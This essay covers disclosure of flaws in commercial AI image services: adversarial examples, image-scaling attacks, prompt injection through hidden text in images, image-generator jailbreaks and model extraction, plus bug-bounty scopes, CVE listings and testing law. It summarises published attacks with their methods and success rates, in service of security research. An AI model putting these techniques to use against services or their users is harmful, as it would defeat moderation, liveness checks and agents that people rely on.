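# Disclosing flaws in commercial AI image services to their providers, and the role of bug bounties

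## Commercial image services, their flaws and the practice of coordinated disclosure

A commercial AI image service takes in or produces images using a model that runs on the provider's own machines. Customers send a picture or a written request over the internet and receive a result. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba sell such services, as do smaller firms such as Clarifai. Some are very cheap to use, and therefore to test. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) found prices between $0.17 and $1.50 per thousand queries on five large platforms, and ran all their experiments within the free quotas.

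Outside researchers who test commercial image services find pictures that a service labels wrongly, or requests that it fulfils against its own rules. They then have to decide whom to tell and when to publish. Under coordinated disclosure, they first tell the provider (the company that runs the service) and publish after an agreed or announced delay.

### Five kinds of service

Labelling services return the names of things in a picture, such as "dog" or "snow". Moderation services similarly look for content that a website wants to keep out, such as pornography or violence. Text-reading services turn the words in a photograph into searchable text. Face-verification services compare the face in front of a camera with a stored photograph. They often include a liveness check, which tests whether the face belongs to a person who is present rather than to a photo or synthetic video.

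The other two kinds produce something new. A vision-language model takes images and text together and outputs text or actions, so a user can photograph a bill and ask what is due. An image generator creates a picture from a written description, sometimes starting from a picture the user supplies.

One product can do several of these jobs. By 2017, Google's Cloud Vision API (an API is an interface through which one program calls another) could label objects, find faces, read text and rate pictures for adult or violent content. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) describes tests of the service at the University of Washington.

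### The path of an image, and where flaws sit

When a seller uploads a photograph of a teapot to an online marketplace, the marketplace may pass it to a labelling and moderation service. The service decodes the file and shrinks the picture, because many models accept only one small size. VGG19 and ResNet-50, two widely used public models, take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels (Goodman, 2020, *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*). A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would lose more than 99% of its pixels when shrunk to that size. The service may then filter the picture for noise or check it against a list of banned content. Next the model computes scores, which a last step turns into an answer. Moderation services raise a warning when a score passes a threshold, according to Li and colleagues, and some send doubtful pictures to a human reviewer.

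Ordinary software bugs can occur anywhere along this path, and in the accounts and storage around it. For example, an access control mistake could let one customer open another customer's uploaded photographs. Such a bug has nothing to do with AI, and any security team would recognise it.

The shrinking step is vulnerable to an image-scaling attack, in which the attacker builds a picture whose content changes when the service shrinks it. For example, a person looking at the full-size file might see a flower bed, while the model would receive a road sign.

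An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model itself gets it wrong while a person still sees the original content. When Hosseini and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a teapot, Google's service returned "Biology" as its top label.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content, including an image, that a model follows against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a product photograph might contain faint lettering that instructs a shopping assistant to recommend that product above all others. Hidden text of this kind was demonstrated before vision-language models were common. Borkar and Chen (2021), in *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, embedded text in 40 pictures, and in 90% of them Google's text-reading service recognised words that people missed at a quick look. The words were a harmless "Hello World", but hidden text can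 become an injection when a model treats text in a picture as a command.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its provider has forbidden. Users of image generators usually do this by rewording a request for a banned picture until it passes the filters. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injections, in which the user is normally the victim rather than the attacker.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, define extraction as an attempt to duplicate a model by querying it and learning from the replies. They copied a small digit-recognition model on Amazon's machine-learning service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They had trained the model in their own account, so nobody lost anything. The precise confidence values in the replies made the copying easy, and some copies also revealed information about the training data.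 Li and colleagues consider the same method impractical against a commercial image model with hundreds of millions of parameters, so the figure of 650 queries cannot be assumed to apply to one.

### What hosting changes

Only the provider of a commercial image service can repair a flaw in it. The provider changes the model or the code on its own machines, and every customer receives the change automatically, often without knowing. With installed software, the maker writes a patch that each user has to install. Customers of an image service can at most work around a flaw, for instance by filtering pictures before they send them, or stop using the service.

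Hosting also makes it hard for researchers to know which version of a model they are testing. The provider may replace the model between tests without notice, and outsiders often see no version number. They have to use the test date instead, as Hosseini and colleagues did when they recorded in a footnote that they ran their experiments through Google's website on 7 April 2017.

A service's outputs help only a little in explaining its flaws. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that Google's labelling service at the time gave no full list of possible labels, returned a different number of labels for different pictures, and gave confidence scores that did not seem to be probabilities. Researchers therefore guess at causes. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, found that noise,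 rotation and colour changes altered the top label in nearly every picture at Google, Microsoft and Clarifai but in only about half at Amazon. They speculated that Amazon had put more work into preprocessing but could not check. A finder who sees only the outputs can prove that a service fails on an input but can rarely say why, so a report that claims to know the cause deserves some suspicion.

This secrecy makes attacks harder, but Goodman and Wei call the protection a "(false) sense of security" because they needed only ordinary access to the service.

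### Full, private and coordinated disclosure

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, whether or not a fix exists. Its supporters argue that publicity forces slow companies to act and lets users protect themselves. Critics answer that attackers read it too. The case for full disclosure is weaker for hosted services than for installed software because users can do little with the warning, but publicity still puts pressure on the provider.

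Private disclosure is the other extreme, in which the finder tells only the provider and lets it decide whether to tell anyone else. This gives attackers the least help, but it also removes the provider's main reason to hurry. A marketplace that relies on a moderation service may never learn that the service could be bypassed.

Coordinated disclosure sits between the two. The finder reports the flaw to the provider privately, keeps the details secret for a period (the embargo), and then publishes them. Readers then learn about the flaw and whether the provider fixed it during the embargo.

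Many people call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure", but the word "responsible" is contested. It implies that a researcher who publishes early has behaved irresponsibly, however the provider handled the report, and it implies no matching duty for a provider that leaves the report unanswered for a year. "Coordinated" describes the procedure without assigning blame.

Providers can invite reports through a vulnerability disclosure programme, a published channel with rules for reporting flaws but no payment. A bug bounty programme also pays for reports that qualify. Both kinds of programme have a scope, which is the products and kinds of flaw they cover. Many include a safe harbour, the provider's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. When a report arrives, the provider's staff triage it, which means making a first assessment of whether it is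 valid, new and serious.

Two international standards cover the company's side of disclosure. The first, ISO/IEC 29147 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2018), gives vendors "requirements and recommendations" on disclosing vulnerabilities in products and services. It includes guidance on receiving reports, and its annexes contain sample policies and communications. The standard has covered hosted services from the beginning, since the first edition (ISO, 2014), now withdrawn, expressly named online services. That edition also covered how vendors should share information about the resolution of a flaw.

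The second standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the vendor's internal work between receiving a report and disclosing the flaw. The catalogue entry for CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 29147:2020* (2020), the European adoption of the first standard, describes that work as testing and remediation. A provider that followed both standards would have a channel for receiving reports and a process for handling them, and would then issue a public statement.

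Neither document gives a researcher a right to any of this. ISO addresses 29147 to vendors who "choose to practice vulnerability disclosure", so a provider that ignores reports breaks no rule in it. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2024, but a revision seems to be coming. The Serbian standards catalogue lists ISO/IEC (2018) at stage 90.92, ISO's code for a standard that is to be revised, with the date 26 September 2025.

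### The 2017 Cloud Vision test and other early cases

The University of Washington test came soon after Google released the Cloud Vision API, with a demonstration page where anybody could submit a picture. Hosseini and colleagues took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and added impulse noise, which turns a random share of the colour values in a picture fully dark or fully bright. They started at a noise density of 5% and raised it in steps of five percentage points until the service returned completely different labels. This happened at an average density of 14.25%, and by 35% it had happened with every picture. In a further test on 40 photographs of faces, the service stopped finding the face at an average density of 23.8%.

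Noise at these levels is easy to see. The team relied on its own judgement that people would still recognise the objects, and reported no trial with human viewers. But the noise was random and required no knowledge of the model, so a bad camera might produce something similar by accident. To test a remedy, the team ran the noisy pictures through a standard noise filter first, and the service returned mostly the same labels as for the originals.

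The researchers had a repeatable failure, a date and a plausible fix, which is most of what a provider could want from a report. The paper contains no statement that they sent one to Google. The university announced the result on 25 April, 18 days after the experiments, in UW ECE's *UW Security Researchers Show that Google's AI Tool for Image Analysis Cannot Cope with Noise* (2017), which does not mention any contact with Google either.

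This was common. The same team had run a similar test on 24 March, two weeks before its Cloud Vision experiments. In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) changed what Google's video-labelling service returned by inserting an unrelated still picture at intervals. In December, the research group labsix published *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a post describing an altered photograph of skiers that Google's service labelled as a dog. The group invited readers to download the pictures and try them on Google's demonstration page, which amounts to full disclosure with a working sample.

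| Test | Service | Result at the time | Statement that the provider knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Amazon and BigML prediction services | Copies that matched the target on all tested inputs | Yes, notice in February 2016 |
| Hosseini and colleagues, March 2017 | Google video labelling | Top label matched the inserted picture in all 12 combinations | None |
| Hosseini and colleagues, April 2017 | Google Cloud Vision | Labels changed for all 100 pictures at 35% noise | None |
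| labsix, December 2017 | Google Cloud Vision | Skiers labelled as a dog | None |
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | Moderation at Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba | Simple image processing bypassed the detectors in about 100% of cases | Yes, undated |
| Goodman, 2020 | Labelling at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai | Over 90% success with two queries per picture | None |
| Borkar and Chen, 2021 | Object detection at Microsoft, Google, Sightengine and PicPurify | 52%, 36%, 9% and 2% success | None |

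Of the researchers who ran the six tests from 2017 to 2021, only Li and colleagues wrote that they had reported the flaws to the platforms. They said they received "very active and positive acknowledgements", but not when, or whether anyone fixed anything. The others may have contacted providers without mentioning it in their papers. But researchers who had followed a disclosure procedure would have had good reason to say so, and Tramèr and colleagues did it in a footnote. Part of the explanation may be that machine-learning researchers thought they were measuring robustness, not reporting security holes. Whether a wrong label counts as a vulnerability is still disputed.

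The success rates should be interpreted with care. Microsoft's service gave the wrong top label to 42 of Goodman's 100 cat photographs before he altered any of them, and he does not say that he excluded these when counting successes. Li and colleagues discarded pictures that a detector had missed from the start, which makes their figures easier to trust.

Later work found Google's labelling service still open to attack. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports changing the top label on 91 of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture, and *PuriDefense* (2024) reports another success, on a single photograph of a dog. These results do not show how the service performs in 2026, or whether Google acted on the Washington result. The later teams used different and subtler alterations, which could have succeeded even if Google had added the noise filter in May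 2017.

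## Deciding whether a finding counts as a vulnerability

Every image classifier makes errors, most of them without any attacker involved, and no provider could treat each one as a security incident. When a researcher reports a wrong label, the people triaging the report have to decide whether the error would be useful to an attacker.

### Four questions in triage

Four questions settle most cases. Does the finding cross a security boundary, meaning a limit the system should enforce on what a person may do? Does it harm anyone other than the person exploiting it? Can someone else reproduce it? Could the provider fix it with a discrete change, such as correcting a line of code?

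These questions match the reasons companies give for rejecting reports about AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of companies that sell AI products. Eight companies excluded flaws without a demonstrable impact, seven excluded what they regarded as expected model behaviour, five excluded results that nobody could reproduce reliably, and two excluded flaws they could not patch.

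For memory-corruption bugs, the answer to all four questions is usually yes. OpenCV is an open-source library for opening and processing pictures. In 2016, two such bugs in it received CVE identifiers (numbers in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities): CVE-2016-1516 and CVE-2016-1517. A malformed picture could crash a program that used the library, and CVE-2016-1516 could also let an attacker run code on the machine. Someone who had permission only to submit a picture might then control the computer that processed it and harm its owner. The same file normally has the same effect on every copy of the same version, and the developers can correct the faulty code.

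An attacker with that much control could also change what a classifier returns by overwriting the numbers that represent every picture in memory, including other users' pictures. An adversarial example can produce the same wrong label without any faulty line of code. Much of the dispute over AI vulnerabilities is about whether that difference should matter.

### One wrong label in four settings

If a faint pattern added to a picture makes a model detect something that is not there, the seriousness of the error depends on how the model's answer is used.

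If the owner of a photo album searches for "dog" and gets a picture of skiers, the provider has a quality problem rather than a vulnerability. The label does not control access to anything, and people can usually cause such errors only in their own pictures. The provider may still want to know, and a product feedback form is enough to report it.

When a website uses the service for moderation, the pattern makes a banned picture look harmless, and people see it without having chosen to. No moderation service catches everything, and a website that sets a threshold accepts that some banned pictures will pass, so a single miss is weak evidence of a vulnerability. A method that works on nearly any picture is stronger evidence, because it makes the service useless against anyone who knows the method. Li and colleagues reported such a method in 2019, when simple image processing got past the detectors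 of five companies. A website could respond by sending more pictures to human reviewers, though this would mean more false alarms. The provider would probably have to retrain the model.

In a liveness check, the pattern makes a printed photograph pass for a person in front of the camera. The attacker gets into someone else's account, so it is clear which boundary was crossed and who the victim is. The pattern doesn't have to work every time, because the attacker needs only one success. If the picture works once in 20 attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 40% chance of getting in. Limiting the number of attempts would be a discrete fix that reduces the danger immediately without changing the model.

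An agent is software that acts on a model's answers without waiting for a person. Suppose a shopping agent is looking for a particular camera, and a seller's altered photograph makes it buy a cheap copy. The buyer loses money through a decision the seller controlled. The possible damage depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent only suggests products, the buyer may notice the mistake, but an agent with a stored credit card can complete the purchase first. The best fix may again be outside the model, such as requiring the buyer's confirmation before payment.

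The provider of a general labelling service often cannot tell which of these settings applies, because one customer may use a model to sort holiday photographs while another uses it to screen marketplace listings. If a finder reports only a wrong label, the provider may reply that it harms nobody. A report that also shows a realistic use in which somebody relies on the label helps the triage team judge the potential harm.

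### Does the mechanism matter?

On one view, only the violated security property matters. If an attacker reads another customer's files, the provider should treat it as a vulnerability whether the attacker inserted a command into a database query or hid an instruction in a photograph. This suits security teams, who already know how to rate a data leak and would not have to rewrite their rules for each new attack. It also excludes errors that violate no security property, such as a photo album mislabeling a picture.

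Disclosure policies give this view some support. Piao and colleagues found that AI flaws were in scope in 29 of the 32 mentions where companies defined them by the security goal at stake, such as authorisation or access to data. Companies more often excluded flaws named after a technique, such as jailbreaking, or after a consequence that traditional security does not cover. Piao and colleagues suggest that AI may differ mainly because people expect the product to prevent harm.

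Defining a vulnerability as a violated property works only when the property is clear. Account ownership is clear because an account either belongs to the person who opened it or does not. A moderation gate enforces a score that its owner knows will sometimes be wrong. If the gate normally misses 2% of banned pictures and an attacker raises that to 10%, the attacker has weakened a protection, but triagers cannot tell from the property alone whether this is a violation or ordinary error.

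People who want separate rules for model flaws argue that these flaws are statistical. Programmers write a conventional program's instructions, so they can usually find the faulty one. A model's behaviour comes from training data, and retraining it on the pictures that fooled it may leave it open to others, so there may be no complete patch. It may also be unclear whether two reports with different pictures describe the same weakness. Rules written for models could settle such questions in advance, for instance by stating how often an attack must succeed, and on how many pictures, to count as a vulnerability.

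Microsoft was early to write such rules. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) supplemented the company's existing triage criteria with a list for AI and machine-learning issues. The list left open whether severity should depend on the outcome, but in Microsoft's later classification it does.

Both views lead to the same answer for the liveness check. They differ on flaws that do diffuse harm, such as a moderation bypass or a jailbreak, which may leave many people worse off without giving the attacker access to anyone's account.

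### Adversarial examples in the public catalogues

In March 2020, CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that relays reports between finders and vendors, published note VU#425163 on adversarial examples. Its notes normally concern particular products, but this one describes a flaw in gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors.

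CERT/CC formally defines a trained model f as vulnerable if, given a picture x that f labels y, someone can find another picture x′, at a distance of less than ε from x, that f labels y′, where y′ is an arbitrarily different label. The definition doesn't specify ε. An ordinary picture keeps its label if the change is small enough, so whether a given service is vulnerable depends on the value chosen for ε.

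This flaw would fail the fourth triage question because CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. CERT/CC recommended training on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but not impossible, and adding other defences around the model. It also warned that preprocessing the input does not work against an adversary who knows about it. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues tried a noise filter that restored most labels under random noise, but by this reasoning the filter would not stop someone who designed an image to get past it.

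The CERT/CC note is a precedent for calling something a vulnerability when no patch exists, but it is of little use to someone reporting a specific flaw. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note describes no specific instance, and it left the severity fields blank. It explained that the impact depends on what the model is used for, and gave examples ranging from a wrong transcription to a car changing lanes.

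Three of the note's four writers took the idea further in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), a thought experiment about how vulnerability management would have to adapt if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. The hypothetical framing suggests that practice was still far from assigning them.

The other catalogue entry, *CWE-1039*, comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of error that lead to vulnerabilities, whereas a CVE identifier belongs to one vulnerability. The US non-profit MITRE added the entry in 2018 and last revised it in April 2026. It covers products that automatically recognise images, audio or other complex data but fail to detect or handle inputs that someone has altered so that the product recognises the wrong thing.

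According to MITRE, when a product relies on classifications for security-critical decisions, any misclassification can introduce a vulnerability, and the consequences depend on how the application uses the algorithm. By that reasoning, a misclassification in the liveness check counts as a vulnerability, but one in the photo album does not. MITRE also puts jailbreaks under the same entry and equates them with prompt injection, although the two usually harm different people.

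Analysts may file a CVE record under CWE-1039 only after careful review. MITRE asks them to look for the original mistake first, and concedes that this part of its list lacks detail, perhaps because researchers have done little to classify such weaknesses. Analysts apply the category unevenly. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page of a public vulnerability database, includes a 2023 flaw that let crafted network traffic get past the inspection engine in several Cisco products, although the record contains no mention of machine learning.

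In April 2025, a flaw in Microsoft's Windows Hello, which lets people log in with their face or fingerprint, received the identifier CVE-2025-26644. The flaw allowed an unauthorised attacker to impersonate someone locally by means of altered input. The GCVE summary does not specify which kind of login failed, but the case shows that a flaw exploited through adversarial input can get a CVE identifier like any other when it defeats a login. Windows is installed software, and hosted services raise separate problems with identifiers.

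### Microsoft's and Google's criteria

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a table for rating flaws in AI systems. In the version of November 2024, Microsoft includes a row called "Input Perturbation", and its example is an altered image that a classifier gets wrong. The severity depends on what the attacker gains:

| What the altered input lets an attacker do | Microsoft's rating |
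|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no action by the user | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to do something, such as click | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the model's output | Content-related issue |

Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI. The shopping agent would probably rate as critical if it paid without asking, and as important if the buyer had to click first. The photo album would be a content-related issue. Read literally, the table would also put the moderation gate in that category, because an attacker who gets a banned picture past it doesn't take anyone's data or act on anyone's behalf. That is a strange result for a company that sells moderation, and a triage team might well decide otherwise, since Microsoft describes the table as a guideline and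 reserves the right to classify flaws not listed there.

Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, a misclassification qualified if an adversary could reliably trigger it in a security control and abuse the result. It was out of scope if the wrong output offered no "compelling attack scenario" and no feasible way to harm Google or its users. Google's first criteria for AI reports, published in October 2023, used the same test (Google, 2023).

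A moderation gate could pass this test if Google regards moderation as a security control. The rules did not define the term, but one of their examples suggests that moderation could count. A technique for posting masses of fake reviews on Google Maps without detection would qualify, but a report of one business with suspicious ratings would not. By analogy, a general method of getting past a filter should count, but a single picture that got past it should not. The answer is less clear when a customer has built the gate on a Google labelling service, because the security control then belongs to the customer.

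The March 2025 test may no longer apply. In October 2025 Google moved AI issues out of the abuse programme into a new one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that two Google managers admitted the scope "wasn't always clear". The new programme sorts accepted flaws into eight categories. Ionut Arghire of SecurityWeek reported that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend). A finder with a misclassification therefore needs to check the new rules.

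The Russian search company Yandex applies a similar test of harm to others. Its September 2025 rules cover its image-generation model, YandexART. Under Yandex's *AI / ML Security*, a prompt injection in a product description qualifies if it changes the product's place in search results, but an injection that only changes the style of a picture the model draws for the attacker does not.

### Reasons for exclusion, and replies

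Providers have explained their exclusions mostly in connection with jailbreaks, but several of their reasons would also apply to misclassification. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Duplicate reports are hard to identify, and the programme pays only the first reporter. A model may also have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, so full mitigation may be infeasible.

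The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is convincing when a chatbot insults someone who asked it to, but weaker for an image generator. If a user gets a generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the victim is someone outside the session. Google itself accepts that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and has separate channels for reports about content.

Duplicate reports are a problem for a programme that pays the first finder, though a narrower scope would help. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote concentrates on universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many forbidden requests. Two reports of the same general method are easier to recognise as duplicates than two rewordings of the same prompt.

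OpenAI made the argument about patches most directly when it called model security issues unsuitable for bug bounties because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" (quoted by Piao and colleagues). Piao and colleagues reply that a vendor who argues this seems to admit that it sells a product it cannot repair directly, and perhaps cannot repair at all. They add that conventional software is also too complex to be completely secure, yet its makers still accept reports and improve their defences over time. Anthropic took this more hopeful view when it expanded its bounty to cover safeguards.

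Google's figures suggest that reports on models can lead to changes. In its first year of rewards for generative AI, Google received over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to mitigate something, a rate similar to that of its wider programme. The comparison is limited because jailbreaks were out of scope and a mitigation may not be a complete fix.

For generative services, the strongest objection to a report is that the flaw is hard to reproduce. Google explained that a clear report with a video is sometimes not enough, because closely related models answer differently, tuning changes over time, and the same input may produce the bad result only once in a hundred tries. At that rate, a triager would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw. Finders can help by stating how many attempts they made and how many produced the bad result.

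The objection is weaker for classifiers. Google's criteria described adversarial perturbation as producing a "deterministic" output, meaning the same input gives the same result. A classifier that gets a saved picture wrong should therefore get it wrong again until the provider changes the model or something around it.

Severity remains hard to agree on. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed an industry framework for rating jailbreaks, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The framework is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A common scale would address the complaint that jailbreaks can't be compared, but it would not oblige any provider to accept reports of them.

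### What 264 vendors accept

Google and Microsoft have unusually detailed rules. To find out what the rest of the industry does, Piao and colleagues compiled a list of 264 companies from the market analyst Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each company's disclosure policy by checking bug bounty platforms, standard website security files, search engines and the company's own site. They collected the policies by August 2025.

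The researchers found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the 264 companies (36%), not even a security email address. The other 168 had a policy or at least a contact. Only 48 companies (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two researchers first coded 100 units independently and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also used archived pages and the platforms' change logs to trace 205 changes to AI-related policy text since 2018.

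Piao and colleagues divide the companies into three profiles. They call 46 companies proactive because these clarify how to report AI issues. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports. Twenty-nine, including Amazon and Apple, cover AI issues under their existing rules, and eight, including OpenAI, direct them to a separate channel that offers no reward.

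The largest group is the 115 companies whose policies do not mention AI. This does not necessarily mean that they refuse AI reports. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. The remaining 103 companies are restrictive. Of these, 96 have no reporting channel, and only seven had a policy that explicitly rejected AI reports.

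Within the policies that mention AI, the researchers counted 140 statements that a kind of flaw was in or out of scope. The kinds most relevant to image services came out as follows:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
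| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are safer to use than the percentages in the text, because some of the percentages are inconsistent. For example, Piao and colleagues give the acceptance rate for harmful output as 45% in one passage and 42% in another. The count is 10 out of 22, which is 45%.

At least 259 of the 264 companies took no position on adversarial examples. There were only five mentions, four in scope and one out, which is too few to show much about whether companies accept them. Even if the five were a random sample, they would be compatible with an acceptance rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, and one company changing its mind would move the result from 80% to 60%. They are not a random sample, because companies that name adversarial examples have probably thought about them more than most.

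Counting programs as "in scope" also leaves out the conditions they set. Google's rules in March 2025 accepted some adversarial perturbations and rejected others, so Google could have been counted either way. With so few programs, small errors matter. For example, Piao and colleagues attribute to Microsoft a definition of adversarial perturbation that appears almost word for word in Google's rules.

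The gap between jailbreaks and model extraction is larger and easier to believe. Extraction threatens the provider's own property, so the provider has a reason to want reports, whereas the harm from a jailbreak often falls on other people. Even so, companies were slow to accept reports of extraction. Piao and colleagues date the first academic attack to the 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, and the first policies that explicitly accepted such reports to 2023, at Google and Microsoft.

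The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. The database depends heavily on news reports, so it probably contains too many visible harms and too few security failures that attract little attention. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted such issues as vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least monitor these harms and offer a dedicated way to report them, but do not conclude that bounties should cover them.

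The survey is an indirect guide to image services. None of Gartner's nine categories is specific to them, and several cover other kinds of product, such as programming assistants and software testing. Specialist makers of moderation services or liveness checks may therefore be missing from the survey.

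## Testing a live image service within the law and the provider's terms

Every test of a hosted image service runs on the provider's computers, through an account the provider can close, and perhaps alongside other customers' work. Testers of installed software, by contrast, can usually work on their own copy. How far a tester of a hosted service may go depends on computer-misuse law, anti-circumvention law and the contract the tester accepted when opening the account.

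### Computer-misuse law

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, and it allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warn that AI developers could use it to sue researchers who access models in unintended ways, though they say the legal analysis of adversarial attacks is complicated.

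An adversarial example is an altered picture that goes through the same interface as any other upload and gives the customer no extra access. A malformed image file that runs code on the provider's server does give extra access, so it looks much more like unauthorised access, although the customer only uploaded a picture in both cases.

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The tester must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results primarily to make such systems or their users safer. Extortion does not count as good-faith research, even if the person doing it calls it research. Breaking an access restriction in a website's terms is not enough by itself for a federal charge. The department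 concentrates on people who had no authorisation, or who knowingly entered a part of a computer that was closed to them, such as other users' email.

The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a provider can still sue and states can apply their own laws. It also covers only research into a "security flaw or vulnerability", so the dispute over what counts as a vulnerability has legal consequences. A test of a liveness check easily fits the definition, but a test of whether an image generator draws nearly all surgeons as men probably does not. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, similarly says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department's announcement is now in its web archive, so testers should check the current text in section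 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors.

Directive 2013/40/EU requires EU member states to criminalise intentional access to an information system without right when the person gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Under its preamble, breaking a website's terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. But the directive has no general exemption for uninvited good-faith research, and each country writes its own offences, so a tester in Europe has to look up national law.

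### Anti-circumvention law

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption for work on the trustworthiness of generative AI. In October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing it in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), mainly because it thought the research did not violate Section 1201.

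The Office looked at filters outside the model, hidden instructions added to a user's prompt, and safety training. It concluded that none of them effectively controls access, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through in ordinary use. It found no sign that a service processes a jailbreak differently from other prompts. It also did not consider it circumvention for a banned researcher to open a new account with valid credentials. The Office worried that an exemption would imply that such research was otherwise illegal.

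By the same reasoning, sending an altered photograph through the normal interface is probably not circumvention either, although the Office was not considering classifiers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that commented on the petition, disagreed on one point, arguing that a jailbreak does bypass a technical measure if it makes a model reveal its hidden instructions.

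Breaking encryption is riskier. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that section 1201 probably still forbids independent AI researchers to do this for purposes other than security. This could affect someone who takes apart a provider's mobile app to see what it does with photographs. The U.S. Copyright Office has since opened its next round of exemptions, with petitions due by 24 August 2026, but renewed exemptions would not start until October 2027.

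### Service terms and suspended accounts

A test can be legal under both statutes and still break the provider's terms. Longpre and colleagues examined the terms of popular AI systems in early 2024 and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what safety researchers do, including jailbreaks and attempts to get past the safeguards of image generators. Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

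These terms may have changed since, so a tester of a labelling or moderation service should check the current ones for clauses on reverse engineering, automated queries and training other models on the outputs. The clause on training matters most for extraction, which consists almost entirely of training a model on the service's outputs.

Providers can enforce their terms by closing an account, so they rarely need a court. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check whether each suspension was unfair. By contrast, the U.S. Copyright Office found no concrete example of anyone abandoning research because of section 1201, so suspension is the more likely risk for most testers.

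The best-documented case involves Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, who was investigating whether Midjourney reproduced other people's work. Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too without refunding his subscriptions. Longpre and colleagues say that such costs quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and that Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. The Copyright Office found the case less persuasive because Southen had completed the work and nobody had shown how the cost compared with a normal research budget.

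Suspensions can also distort what researchers study. *Masterkey*, a study of chatbot jailbreaks, left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because repeated failed attempts got accounts suspended. It reported no suspensions when testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots. A service that suspends testers quickly may look safer in the literature only because fewer people have tested it. Longpre and colleagues add that fear of repercussions may lead researchers to choose text over more provocative images, though they base this on informal talks with people who had decided to do the research anyway.

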